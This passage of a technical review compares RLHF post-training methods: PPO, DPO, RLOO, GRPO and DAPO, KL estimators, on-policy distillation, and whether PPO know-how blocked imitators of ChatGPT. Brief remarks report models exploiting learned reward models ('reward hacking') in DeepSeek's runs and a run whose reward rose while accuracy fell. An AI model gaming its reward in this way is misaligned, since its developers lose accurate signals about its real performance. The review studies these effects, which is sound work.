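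Shi and colleagues use this theory to explain the 2024 results. They argue that PPO should win on APPS, where program tests give a perfect reward, and in the study by Ivison and colleagues, who had a good reward model. This is plausible, but nobody measured how limited the models in those studies were. The part of the theory that assumes perfect optimization also can't explain the ablation on APPS, where PPO scored 18.0 or 44.4 percent with the same reward and network. That difference came from how well PPO optimized and from the moving reference.

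### Fresh answers or a better loss

PPO's lead over offline DPO could come from its loss or from training on answers newly sampled from the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two by running DPO at several points between offline and online. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. The team used GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value head, in place of PPO.

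| Training | Math500, accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, generator refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO roughly matched GRPO in mathematics and beat it on this chat test, and both were far ahead of offline DPO. Refreshing the generator every ten updates worked nearly as well as refreshing it after every update. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work in which PPO on a fixed dataset, with a frozen reference model, performed about as well as offline DPO. Much of PPO's lead in 2024 may therefore have come from training on fresh answers. The programming results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation less well, since iterative DPO also used new samples and still fell below the SFT model. However, it sampled only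 five programs from the base model for each APPS problem, while PPO went through the problems 16 times.

Online DPO also required practical know-how. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly, and raising Adam's epsilon made this less frequent. In mathematics, answers could collapse to very short ones unless the reference model was updated along with the generator. Refreshing every 100 updates worked for mathematics but was too unstable for chat.

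### Unequal tuning

When PPO loses a comparison, the reason may be that the researchers didn't run it well. On the introductory APPS problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2 percent with iterative DPO, 18.0 percent with basic PPO and 44.4 percent with PPO plus all three additions. If Xu and colleagues had stopped at basic PPO, they would have reported that DPO did better. The same doubt applies to the original DPO experiments, which had no working PPO model for dialogue.

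The study by Xu and colleagues may also have favored PPO. For DPO, they searched over batch sizes and tried a few values of β, but kept the learning rate at one millionth, although the learning rate had mattered most for Zephyr. They trained DPO for two passes on dialogue and one on programming, compared with five and 16 for PPO. They also added several measures to stabilize PPO and used validation data to choose its best checkpoint. A shorter DPO run was reasonable because further training made it worse on code, but a lower learning rate might have prevented that.

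In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias by giving 17 algorithms equal search budgets. After talking to the methods' developers, they chose three settings for each algorithm and tried three values of each. In more than 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best methods included DPO, GRPO and a version of REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, but not PPO. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so their result agrees with the finding that DPO does well on fresh answers, even though it seems to contradict the 2024 studies.

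An equal budget doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. If one in five configurations worked well for DPO but only one in 50 for PPO, 27 random tries (the size of a grid with three values for each of three settings) would almost certainly include a good configuration for DPO, but would include one for PPO only 42 percent of the time. The best runs also tended to use the lowest learning rates in the grid, so even lower ones might have changed the ranking. The model that judged the answers was right only about 70 percent of the time, which makes methods look closer than they are. A method with a true win rate of 70 percent would appear to win 58 percent of the time.

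*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) instead used fixed settings in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models. Its main comparison didn't include PPO, but it shows how much the conclusion can depend on model size. On grade-school mathematics, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7 percent, against 49.1 for DPO) and the best at 7 billion (85.8 against 83.9). At 1.5 billion parameters, none of 19 alternatives to the DPO loss was significantly better than DPO, but with five runs each and a strict correction for multiple tests, even a lead of 4.1 points didn't count as significant.

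SimPO's poor result may also be due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, which is far too low for SimPO's averaged log probabilities. With SimPO's required gap set to 0.5, an implied preference probability of 0.90 would require an average difference of 27 nats per token, far more than occurs in ordinary text.

A fair test of DPO against PPO would start both from the same SFT model, train the reward model on the same pairs that DPO uses, and compare answers of similar length. It would include online DPO, to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training on fresh answers, and would state whether PPO had extra prompts. It would also use the same rule to choose settings and checkpoints for both methods. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chooses them by win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, without using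 the test scores.

How much tuning a comparison should allow depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to learn which method can produce the better model, experts should tune each until its results stop improving. If it is to learn which method a newcomer should use, the comparison should set a fixed limit on tuning and plot the best score against both the number of configurations tried and the computing time, because one PPO run takes more computation than one offline DPO run.

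Repeated runs must also differ from one another. Li found that the program never passed the random seed to the code that orders the training data, so three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18 percent. After the fix, DPO's average at that model size fell to 49.1 percent, and two runs of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.4 and 16.5 percent.

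## GRPO and the return of implementation details in reasoning models

DPO removed both the value head and sampling during training. Other researchers removed only the value head and kept training on newly sampled answers, which had probably given PPO much of its lead over offline DPO. Their methods are shorter to implement than PPO. The best known, GRPO, became the usual way to train reasoning models, but it soon accumulated implementation details of its own.

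### REINFORCE for human preferences

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO guards against destructive updates that are unlikely in RLHF. Most earlier reinforcement learning started from random weights, where one bad update could ruin a policy. RLHF starts from a fine-tuned language model that is already good and gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and switching it off did no harm. Rewards also rose steadily as they moved λ toward 1, where training relies least on the value head's predictions.

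They therefore returned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole answer as a single action. The update follows

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward after the KL penalty, and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

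$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

That average replaces PPO's value head as the estimate of a prompt's expected reward, so training needs one fewer model in memory. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's answer to the reference answer.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
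| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO won every comparison, but the PPO run on Llama seems to have been poor. In the dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. Removing clipping and setting λ to 1, while keeping the value head, closed 20 points of the 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't study how far each method exploits errors in the reward model. The results show that RLHF can work well without a value head, but PPO probably doesn't have to perform as badly as it did here.

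### GRPO on a group of four answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) at about the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to save the memory that a value model takes up. It also doubted that such a model could learn accurate predictions for every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one question and computes

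$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage, and the rest of the update uses PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose a model answers a question four times, and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Their squares add up to 0.75. Dividing that sum by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The result is 0.5 if we divide by 3 instead, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample.

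| Rule | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, variance divided by $G$ | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, variance divided by $G-1$ | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Lambert teaches two versions of GRPO's standard deviation in one lecture, apparently unintentionally. The formula on the slide divides by $G$, but the code calls PyTorch's standard deviation function, which divides by $G-1$ by default. The difference was negligible for whitening, which covers thousands of rewards, but it is 15 percent in a group of four and 3 percent in a group of 16. The factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it acts much like a small change in the learning rate, and Adam largely cancels its effect on the gradient's scale. It does change the weight of the reward term relative to the KL penalty, which GRPO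 adds to the loss separately.

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on grade-school problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH test. DeepSeek updated the model only once per batch, so the probability ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made GRPO famous. The company started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. After 10,400 steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, up from 15.6 percent at the start of training.

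This training used no human preferences. A program can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether a person would like the explanation. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the policy had learned to exploit them in long runs. The finished R1 model went through several more stages, the last of which used reward models for helpfulness and safety. Even there, DeepSeek's V3 model judged the helpfulness pairs, and the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. Lessons from R1-Zero and its imitators are therefore about optimizing a reliable score, and may not hold for RLHF, where the score can be wrong.

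DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a smaller model. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1, it came close. The setting matters more for long answers, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens. At 0.95, only 0.6 percent of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 places earlier, and the rest has to come from the value head's estimates. Someone who tried PPO with the usual default would have concluded that the algorithm was bad at reasoning, when the problem was the value of λ. Ahmadian and colleagues had also found, a year earlier, that a λ of 1 worked better on human-preference tasks.

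Some of the published details need interpretation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clipping threshold ε of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage, 50 times PPO's usual 0.2. Its formula applies the threshold to the probability ratio of a whole answer, whereas the formula in *DeepSeekMath* uses a separate ratio for each token and averages over the answer's length. The resulting limit of 11 times the old probability is very loose for a single token but tight for an answer of 10,000 tokens, where an average rise of 0.03 percent per token would exceed it. The paper's remark that low thresholds cut off the gradients of many tokens suggests that the code applies the threshold to each token separately.

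### From 30 to 50 points on AIME

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the many attempts to repeat DeepSeek's results, shows that training setups using the same algorithm's name could differ widely. Mini-R1 used GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format on 50,000 examples, Light-R1 rewarded accuracy and length, and Xiaomi's MiMo rewarded accuracy alone on 130,000 examples.

The best-documented attempt came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had reported 47 points on AIME 2024 for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an open pretrained model. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran plain GRPO on the same model and got 30. They noted that others had struggled too and suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details. The current version of the R1 paper includes many settings, but some may have been added since then. Lambert had never seen its diagram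 of the training pipeline before 2026 and guessed that DeepSeek had added it for publication in *Nature*.

Yu and colleagues added five changes in turn:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping threshold | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |
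| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 |

**Cut-off answers.** Generation has to stop at some maximum length, and the usual practice is to penalize any answer that reaches it, so a sound argument can get a bad score just for being long. Leaving these answers out of the loss made training more stable and improved results by six points.

With the clipping threshold ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise freely, but one at 0.01 has to stop at 0.012 for that batch. Training therefore reinforced likely tokens more easily than unlikely ones, and some groups came to consist of nearly identical answers. Yu and colleagues raised the upper threshold to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2 to keep rare tokens from vanishing. The difference compounds over batches, so after ten at the limit, a rare token could become about 12 times as likely instead of 6.

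**Overlong answers.** The length penalty now starts before an answer reaches the limit of 20,480 tokens. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly to 1 at the limit, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

**Equal weight for tokens.** GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Long stretches of gibberish are therefore barely penalized. DAPO averages over all tokens at once. This raised the score by only one point, but Yu and colleagues say training became more stable and answer length grew more healthily.

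**Groups without a contrast.** If all 16 answers to a question are right, each equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all are wrong. DAPO throws such groups away and samples more questions until the batch is full. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of a useless group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 answers, the probability that all receive the same reward is 19 percent when the model's success rate $p$ is 0.9 and 72 percent when $p$ is 0.98, so plain GRPO wastes more of its batch as the model improves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Groups of eight would have given no learning signal on 44 percent of the problems, and groups of 16 on 32 percent.

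The stepwise scores are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck in sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and they give one score per version. The steps of one or two points could therefore be noise. Each change was also tested on top of the earlier ones, so the last step might have added fewer than eight points without them.

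The total gain of 20 points is much harder to dismiss and supports the view that the short description of GRPO was not enough to get a competitive result. It doesn't show that DeepSeek used these particular changes. DAPO found one set of details that works, as Huang and colleagues did when they guessed at parts of OpenAI's summarization pipeline. DeepSeek's recipe seems to have been partly different, since it used a far looser clipping threshold and replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

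Two other choices were not part of the stepwise test. DAPO has no KL penalty, since a reasoning model is supposed to move far from its starting point. The team also rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple program can mark with few mistakes. Where the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, for example, the new question asks for the sum of the three integers in it, 19. Even so, the final reward on the training problems often correlated only weakly with accuracy on held-out ones, because the models overfitted.

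### Length and difficulty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces two biases to GRPO's divisions. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Dividing by an answer's length may have caused part of that growth. Suppose two wrong answers have 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −0.58. After the division, each token gets −0.00058 in the short answer and −0.000058 in the long one, so the longer answer receives a smaller penalty per token. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this division by length wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right.

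The PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two other open-source projects also divides by answer length. This has little effect when every summary has about 40 tokens, but reasoning answers can differ in length by thousands of tokens. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") proposes dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum length. DAPO's average over all tokens also gives tokens equal weight within a batch, although Lambert warns that long answers then supply more of the gradient and may encourage verbosity.

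Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's first update on a question is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct answers, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log probability for the correct and the wrong answers. Without the division, σ² takes the place of σ. Take a group of 16 with one correct answer, and assume that the term in brackets is as large as for an evenly split group. With the division, its update is 48 percent as strong as the split group's. Without it, the figure is 23 percent. GRPO thus gives relatively more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy.

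Whether this is a flaw depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions with one adjustable parameter each. The hardest quarter reached a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The simulation did not include a language model, where progress on one question affects others, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Small groups cause another bias that neither version removes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct answers to hard questions get too little credit. If a model solves a question 10 percent of the time, the proper normalized advantage of a correct answer is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$. In a group of four, the estimated advantage can't exceed 1.73, because one correct answer already raises the group's average to 25 percent.

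### The choice of KL estimator

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. DeepSeek's reason was that PPO's penalty accumulates over the tokens and may discourage long answers. GRPO also estimates the divergence differently. For each sampled token, the two estimates are

$$\text{PPO:}\ \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{GRPO:}\ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

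Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. PPO's estimate of the KL divergence is 0.47 when the policy samples the first token and −0.92 when it samples the second. GRPO's estimates are 0.10 and 0.58, respectively. Weighted by how often each token occurs, both methods' estimates average 0.19, the true divergence. GRPO's estimate never goes below zero and varies less.

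But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and there the two behave differently. If a programmer moved PPO's log ratio into the loss unchanged, its gradient on fresh samples would average zero, so the penalty would not hold the policy back at all. The gradient of GRPO's estimate is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

Its average is the gradient of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. In the example, this pulls the policy back about a third more strongly than the usual divergence. If the policy's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the pull would be 11 times as strong as the usual divergence's, and nearly all of it would come from the one sample in a hundred that contains the rare token. A program can therefore report the intended KL divergence while optimizing a different one. How much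 this matters depends on β, which DeepSeek lowered from 0.04 in the 2024 work to 0.001 for R1.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Training a reasoning model requires generating many long answers, which ordinary training software does slowly. Most large training programs therefore use two systems, each with its own GPUs. One samples answers with fast software such as vLLM, the other updates the policy, and the program periodically copies the new weights to the sampler. Lambert says the sampler may be one or more steps behind, which is usually harmless. But even with identical weights, the two systems can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they round numbers differently or do the arithmetic in a different order.

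This resembles the error of ignoring the temperature when porting OpenAI's 2019 code. If the trainer recalculates the old probabilities itself, the ratio in PPO's objective starts at exactly 1, so it hides the mismatch. If the trainer uses the sampler's probabilities, clipping may exclude tokens before the policy has changed.

A program can correct for the mismatch by weighting tokens. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the sampler gave it 0.01, the token turned up half as often as it should have and needs to count double. Weighting a whole answer this way is riskier because small discrepancies accumulate. An average discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is a factor of about 22,000. Long answers cause a similar problem for the ratio between the new and old policies, so a GRPO variant called GSPO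 averages the log ratio over the answer's tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small rounding differences, because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on one practitioner's training runs, treats this as a routine fault. When outputs change after generation is sped up, Verma first checks the KL divergence from 16-bit generation and whether the choice of subnetworks has changed. Verma also warns against storing the sampler's intermediate results in an 8-bit format, a common way to save memory when a model only has to answer users.

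### What developers disclosed in 2026

By 2026, developers of leading open-weight models were publishing recipes with many more stages. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* summarizes them:

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2, January | Supervised fine-tuning, about six specialist teachers, distillation into one model |
| Kimi K2.5, January | Supervised fine-tuning on text, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
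| GLM-5, February | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
| DeepSeek V4, April | More than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | Supervised fine-tuning, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers |

Three of the five use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first trains separate models for fields such as mathematics and programming, usually by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A general model, the student, then writes its own answers, and at every token the loss pulls its probabilities toward those of the teacher for that field. The quantity to minimize is

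$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

This is RLHF's KL penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model and no separate reward. If the student writes a token to which it assigned a probability of 0.60 and the teacher assigns only 0.03, the log ratio at that token is 3.0, a strong signal to avoid it. The student therefore learns which tokens were bad, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The student also trains on its own text rather than on a fixed set of a teacher's answers. Developers adopted the method partly because, when they trained one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks at once, gains in one field eventually reduced performance in another.

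The distillation stage needs no value head or group statistics, but each teacher has usually gone through reinforcement learning first, so the details of GRPO-style training now matter once per specialist. A list of training stages includes few of these details. DAPO came with its training code and data, whereas with open weights alone, outsiders can run a model but can't see how to train it. Verma complains that the research papers each cover one piece, with "the failures edited out", and don't explain the order in which to apply the fixes. In one of Verma's own runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

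Lambert doubts that fuller reports would solve the problem. When companies and nonprofits ask for advice on their recipes, Lambert tells them that useful advice would take 20 hours a week of studying the details, and says that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify. Staffing also limits how complex a recipe can be. A company can assign each specialist model to a different team, but Ai2 kept Olmo 3 to three stages largely because, according to Lambert on Interconnects, the organization could not have managed anything more complicated.

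## Was PPO know-how a barrier to copying?

Outsiders lost a good deal of time to missing details, from the reproduction of OpenAI's summarization model to DAPO's rebuilding of GRPO. But missing details are a barrier to copying only if they stop people who have everything else they need. In early 2023, most would-be imitators of ChatGPT also lacked a strong pretrained model, a large set of human judgments and the computing power for repeated experiments. To be a barrier, the know-how also had to be hidden, but much of it was in public documents that few people had read closely.

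### What makes know-how easy to keep or to lose

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, looks at know-how from the perspective of companies that want to protect it. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, and counts RLHF as one. It describes four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks.

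- **Size** is the amount of information in it. One person can memorize a trick that fits in a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines.
- **Access** is the number of people who need it for their work.
- **Medium** is where it exists: in papers, code, slides or someone's head.
- **Observability** is how much of it an outsider can infer from the finished system.

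The value of this know-how to whoever obtains it also depends on its **transferability**, meaning how well it works on other models and tasks, and its **shelf life**, meaning the time until something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently.

Small insights are the hardest to protect and can also be the most valuable. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

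Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rate PPO-based RLHF or DPO on these properties. The ratings below are based on the reproductions and experiments already described, and apply to each method as it stood in the year given.

| Property | PPO-based RLHF, 2022 | DPO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large as a whole, although most single details fit in a sentence | Very small: a four-line loss and a few settings |
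| Access | Researchers, infrastructure engineers and people who train labelers | Anyone, from the day of publication |
| Medium | Papers, aging code and the memories of staff | A paper with printed code, but good data choices came later |
| Observability | Better answers visible, most settings invisible | Same |
| Transferability | The idea works on any language model, but settings transfer poorly between programs | The idea works widely, and Zephyr's settings also worked for Tülu 2 |
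| Shelf life | Shortened by library defaults and by DPO | No exclusive value to lose |

PPO know-how was easy to leak but hard to reconstruct without help. Someone who had run PPO successfully could pass on the advice "whiten the advantages" in a few seconds. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, that one change more than doubled a model's score. An outsider without such a contact had to find it among dozens of possible changes.

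The RAND report discusses PPO and DPO only briefly. Its appendix says that the choice of an algorithm such as PPO "can matter materially for stability and outcome quality". It adds that DPO often changes "operational complexity and sensitivity", without saying whether it increases or reduces them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also observe that post-training insights frequently combine a training recipe, human or model-generated supervision, and tools that make the process repeatable. DPO simplified the recipe and the tools but still needed the supervision.

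They also imagine an adversary who obtained the core techniques of RLHF before anyone had published them. The adversary would have no finished model, but could improve every language model it trained from then on if it had enough computing power, data and engineers. But the core techniques were never secret for long, since a 2017 paper had described learning from human preferences, so only the implementation details could have prevented outsiders from copying RLHF.

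### Schulman on tacit knowledge

John Schulman led the work on PPO and later the creation of ChatGPT. In a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) would be a moat, meaning a lasting protection against competitors. Schulman thought it was "something of a moat" because it is complex and takes many skilled people. "There's a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge that's required," he said. He thought competitors could build up such an effort, but not immediately.

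This answer concerned post-training as a whole, and Schulman didn't mention PPO's settings. Elsewhere in the interview, Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 was rated about 100 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning 64 percent of direct comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. The factors he listed were the quality and quantity of data, the kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data, but not a better optimizer.

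Some of this know-how was simple. Early versions of ChatGPT produced false claims that they could send emails or order a taxi. Schulman recalls that about 30 training examples, with responses explaining that the model couldn't do such things, were enough to correct this, even for abilities the examples didn't cover. Anyone could have written those examples, but an outsider might have assumed that the problem needed thousands of them, or a different algorithm. OpenAI also learned that labelers found it confusing to judge whether a text completion was helpful, while most people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in a chat.

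Patel also asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He said an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. He suggested several rounds in which people edit the model's own answers and the model then trains on the edited versions. Nobody tested this, but if Schulman is right, an outsider with GPT-3.5 could have managed without PPO by having people do a good deal of editing.

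Those programming experiments are the best evidence that PPO's details could keep people from copying the method. A team with the model, the data and the hardware that stopped at the basic version of PPO would still have done worse than with supervised training alone, because it lacked the know-how. Yet whitening, which fixed most of the problem, had been in OpenAI's public code since 2019.

### What OpenAI had published by early 2023

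By the time ChatGPT made RLHF famous, OpenAI had released two sets of code for applying it to language models and had described the method in several papers, chiefly those of 2019, 2020 and 2022. The 2019 release, *lm-human-preferences*, included working training code, pretrained reward models and the human labels, but not the software for collecting labels. In its announcement, OpenAI said that summarization had required 60,000 labels. With the 2020 code, Stiennon and colleagues released the summarizer and a trained reward model. Many of their comparisons include the labeler's confidence and a note on how the labeler had understood a summary before reading the original post. One summary in the data came from a model called "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10", a name that seems to record the supervised model, the reward model and the KL setting used to produce it.

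| Ingredient | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | The 2019 code, tested with 124 million parameters | Training code for the 2020 and 2022 models |
| PPO settings | Most numbers, spread over three papers and the 2019 code | Which of the 2019 code's choices InstructGPT kept |
| Trained models | GPT-2, reward models, a 1.3B summarizer | GPT-3 and InstructGPT |
| Human judgments | The 2019 labels and 64,832 comparisons of summaries | InstructGPT's prompts, example answers and rankings |
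| Labeling practice | Instructions, screening and pictures of the interface | Answers to labelers' questions in a shared chat room |

The InstructGPT paper describes its PPO setup in detail in an appendix, despite its reputation for secrecy. Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, in batches of 512 split into eight parts, with one pass over each batch. They used a β of 0.02, a clipping threshold of 0.2, a sampling temperature of 1 and no discounting. They started the value model from the reward model and kept a moving average of the policy's weights with a decay rate of 0.992. For the pretraining text they mixed in, they multiplied the gradient by 27.8, a value that would have been hard to guess, and used eight examples per episode.

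They also report that changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, whereas a second pass through its training data quickly led to overfitting. The final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and other starting points worked about as well. Knowing which choices hardly matter saves imitators a lot of work, and the laser builders Collins studied had no such guidance about their electrodes.

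But for PPO training, the appendix does not give λ, Adam's epsilon, or the reward for an answer that reaches the 1,000-token limit without ending, and it does not mention whitening or value clipping. The 2020 paper states λ, and the 2019 code contains a version of the others. A reader could have combined these sources into an almost complete recipe, but would not have known whether it was the one OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

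A team of outsiders did something close to this within months. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing such training methods on simulated human feedback, describes two changes to an existing PPO program. The program whitened the advantages separately within each small part of a batch, which made training unstable when the parts were very small. Averages over a few answers depend heavily on which answers they include, so the same answer could look good in one part and bad in another. The team whitened the advantages over the whole batch instead. They also started the value model from the reward model, as a recent paper had recommended without releasing code.

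The team found one detail in print and the other through its own failed runs, without help from an insider. It settled on batches of 512 and, for human feedback, a β of 0.02, both the same as InstructGPT's. For simulated feedback it needed a β of 0.002, so a published value that worked for one source of preferences could be ten times too large for another.

### Data, compute and a base model

An outsider who knew InstructGPT's settings still lacked its data. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts, which gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties were removed. OpenAI had released fewer comparisons, and only of summaries. Anthropic released dialogue comparisons in 2022, but no outsider had a stream of paying customers' requests like the one OpenAI drew its prompts from.

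One of OpenAI's experiments shows how much the choice of examples mattered. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively. The two models also did slightly worse than OpenAI's SFT model, which had learned from only about 13,000 prompts. All three started from GPT-3 and were trained without PPO, so the difference between them came mostly from the data. The public collections consisted largely of tasks with easily checked answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

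Organizing the human work also took skill. OpenAI screened about 40 contractors, trained them and answered their questions as they worked. The contractors agreed with one another on 73 percent of comparisons. An imitator could read the instructions but would still have to build a similar team, which requires something closer to Schulman's organizational knowledge than to an unwritten implementation detail.

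Computing power limited outsiders mainly in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day.) If an A100 GPU sustains an eighth of that speed, 64 of them would need about a week for the PPO run and about 15 months for the pretraining.

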